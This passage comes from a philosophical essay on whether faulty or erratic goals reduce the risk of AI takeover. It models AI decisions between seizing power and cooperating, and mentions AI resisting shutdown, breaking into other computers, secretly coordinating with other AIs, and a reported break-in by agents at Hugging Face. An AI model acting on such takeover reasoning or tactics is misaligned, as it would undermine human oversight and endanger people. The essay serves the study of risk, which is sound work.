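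How easy an agent is to satisfy can affect which kind of power is more useful to it. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between ruling out one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely, and making one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the expected utility of each choice for an agent that accepts all but one of the outcomes and for an agent that accepts only one. An acceptable outcome is worth 1 and an unacceptable one 0.

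| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome three times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with nine outcomes | 1 | 0.92 |
| Happy with one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please wants to guard against the worst outcome, while the one that is hard to please wants to promote the best. The figures would be the same whether the best outcome was a cure for malaria or a complete count of the sand on Boracay. Tarsney uses such choices to prove that no single ranking of positions by power can always predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Most real choices also involve giving up some options to gain others, so he thinks his positive results may be of limited use for prediction.

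The arguments for catastrophic risk are more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney expects most agents to find this tempting unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would require a great sacrifice. A loss of effectiveness can therefore change an agent's decision by reducing its chance of success. Suppose an AI values near-absolute power at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation with people at 0.6. If it has a 70 per cent chance of success, it will try to take over. If a fault reduces that chance by 30 per cent, to 49 per cent, it will cooperate. But an AI that starts with the same 70 per cent chance and values cooperation at only 0.05 would still try to take over if a fault reduced its chance by 90 per cent, to 7 per cent.

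### Limited goals and irrational goals

Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns. Because its objective is faulty, it supplies only one of them during certain storms. The other town could suffer badly, but the fault doesn't threaten humanity unless the AI also tries to gain or keep power, for example by breaking into other computers to improve its calculations.

Short-term goals are also less dangerous. An AI that cares only about the next hour has little reason to spend months deceiving its developers or collecting resources. Carlsmith also suggests giving AI goals that benefit less from additional resources. Limiting a goal's scope, its time horizon or how much it benefits from more resources could reduce the incentive to seek power, whether or not the goal is rational.

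| | Open to rational criticism | Not open to rational criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Limited in scope | Keeping one lamp lit in an empty room | Keeping the lights on in one hospital |
| Limited in time | Counting as many grains of sand as possible before midnight | Delivering today's parcels before midnight |
| Limited in appetite | Having 32 paperclips | Having enough water to drink |
| Not limited in any of these ways | Making as many paperclips as possible, not counting those made on Tuesdays | Preventing as much suffering as possible |

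An AI with either goal in the last row could almost always use more resources. The limits in the other rows help but are not completely reliable. An AI that wants to keep one hospital lit might stockpile fuel or resist being switched off. Carlsmith points out that a very capable system could do great harm even in a short time, and might find a way to stop its own clock. People also have long-term projects, such as running companies, that they will want AI to take over.

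Goals that keep changing may weaken the incentive to seek power much as short-term goals do. Tarsney assumes that agents expect their values to stay the same. Suppose instead that each month there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI's goal will be replaced by an unrelated one. The AI has only about a 7 per cent chance of still having its present goal after a year, so it has little reason to start a plan that will take a year to give it power. If it could stabilize its goal, it would have a strong reason to do that first, and it would then have the usual reasons to seek power.

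### The sceptics' case about motives

Thorstad thinks that the argument from power-seeking moves too quickly from what would be useful to what an agent will do. He distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization.** Certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

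The argument depends on the last claim, but Thorstad thinks its defenders mostly support the weaker ones. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people would not want to rule the world either, and he thinks this is partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them.

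This objection is serious, and it does not depend on any loss of skill, since Thorstad could be an excellent bank robber and still have no wish to become one. But it also suggests that some irrational ends are more dangerous than rational ones. Many philosophers think any fully rational person would have the concerns that restrain Thorstad. A paperclip maximizer is open to criticism largely because it lacks those concerns, and without them its only reason not to seize power is the risk of failure. An AI that cared about people and also had a pointless fondness for paperclips would still have those concerns.

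In Thorstad's terms, an agent "catastrophically underweights" human disempowerment if it considers disempowerment much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", an agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the disempowerment of humanity. An arbitrary or pointless goal need not involve either. Thorstad points out that an AI would be misaligned if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, but nobody would expect that to cause a catastrophe.

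Thorstad doubts that training will produce the more extreme kinds of misalignment. The usual evidence comes from simple systems, such as one that put a bucket over its head so that it could not see any unwatered tomatoes. Language models understand what people mean much better than such systems do. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

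But Carlsmith had already replied to arguments of this kind that the main difficulty is making a system pursue the right objective for its own sake, not making it understand the objective. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far more capable than the tomato-watering system, and they still did something their developers did not want. Their behaviour does not show that they would have accepted humanity's disempowerment to learn how the test worked, so Thorstad is right that the argument needs more evidence about how far misaligned agents would go. Carlsmith also says that the link between planning and power-seeking is one of the places where his argument is most likely to mislead.

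### Which faults developers would remove

Developers have their own reasons to fix faults that waste an AI's resources. One LessWrong commenter also expects training and competition to select for coherence, because an AI too incoherent to take over the world would also struggle to compete in the marketplace. But developers have much less reason to remove a strange final goal that doesn't affect an AI's work, and they might never notice it.

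This kind of selection would remove the faults that offer some protection and keep those that don't. Developers could then end up with systems that plan extremely well but whose goals are as irrational as before. The faults would protect people mainly from the early systems, which are also the least dangerous.

However, developers do not remove every fault that makes an AI less effective, because a fault may have no effect until after training. Carlsmith mentions a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman in which artificial creatures evolved in an environment where trees hid them from predators. They became so attached to trees that, once they were past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them. The attachment helped the creatures while they could still reproduce, and starving later did not change how many offspring they had. An AI could similarly have a fault that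 did not affect its performance in tests but ruined its first attempt to run a large organization. That failure would be lucky for the people around it, but nobody could count on it in advance.

A weakness is better suited to safety if it interferes with seizing power but not with useful work. Carlsmith discusses specialized systems, such as one that is excellent at a particular kind of scientific research but poor at hacking, persuasion and military strategy. Such a system could be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general one, so developers would have less reason to remove the weakness. The preferential gaps that Thornley proposes are another attempt at a targeted weakness, and both approaches are much more precise than giving a system a foolish final goal.

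### Predicting and bargaining with erratic agents

A weaker AI has more reason to cooperate. Carlsmith expects less capable systems to find it harder to gain, keep and use power, which makes them more willing to accept what people offer. But people have to know what to offer. In the earlier example, an AI with a 49 per cent chance of taking over would cooperate in return for anything it valued at 0.5. If people misjudged its goal, they might offer something it valued at 0.

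A pointless goal does little to hinder bargaining if it is stable. People could offer a paperclip maximizer paperclips, although they might not be able to supply enough of them. People could also bargain with an agent whose goals are arbitrary. Threatening Parfit's man with pain next Tuesday would be useless, because he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, but a threat of pain on Wednesday would work as well on him as on anyone else.

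An AI with erratic ends is harder to bargain with. Suppose an AI agrees on Monday to give up control of a power station on Friday in return for steel. If it no longer wants steel on Friday, it has no reason to keep the agreement. Threats can fail in the same way, because an AI may stop caring about what people threaten to take away. Bales's point that prediction requires some knowledge of what an AI wants matters more here, because that knowledge could quickly become out of date. People could respond by exchanging smaller things more often, but some decisions, such as giving an AI control of a weapon, are hard to divide into small steps.

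The same unreliability could make it harder for AIs to cooperate against people. Carlsmith lists secret coordination with other AI systems as one way an AI might seek power. An AI planning a takeover would be foolish to depend on a partner whose goal might change before the plan was finished. Whether erratic goals help people overall would depend on how much the AI needed allies and how much people needed to make agreements with it.

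Sohl-Dickstein also argues that incoherence has the advantage of being easier to notice. A coherent AI with a bad goal might seem cooperative until it was ready to turn on people, while he expects an incoherent one to misbehave visibly at every stage of development. This is a good reason to worry less about a surprise attack from an incoherent AI. Visible misbehavior also gives developers a chance to remove the incoherence, and they might do so without discovering whether the system also has a bad goal.

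### Accidents in place of a takeover

If incoherence persists, Sohl-Dickstein expects it to cause harm that resembles industrial accidents or misinformation more than a takeover. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up, as a power-seeking agent would. People are therefore more likely to recover from an accident than from a takeover that does the same initial damage.

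The initial damage need not be the same, however. In the example based on Sohl-Dickstein's product, the first agent applies 50 of its 100 units of capability incoherently, and its successor applies 800 of its 1,000. Effective capability grows fourfold, while misdirected capability grows 16-fold. Much of the misdirected capability might be wasted or cancel out, but some of it could do harm. A LessWrong commenter compares the problem to an insurance company that takes on more contracts. Its results become more predictable in percentage terms, but its largest possible loss keeps growing. Similarly, if more powerful systems had half as many accidents but each did ten times as much damage, the expected damage would be five times as high.

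The argument from power-seeking covers only harm from systems that seek power because of problems with their objectives, so it leaves out these accidents. If a fault in an AI's final goals made a takeover less likely but accidents more likely, Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking would fall further than the total risk from AI, which could even rise.
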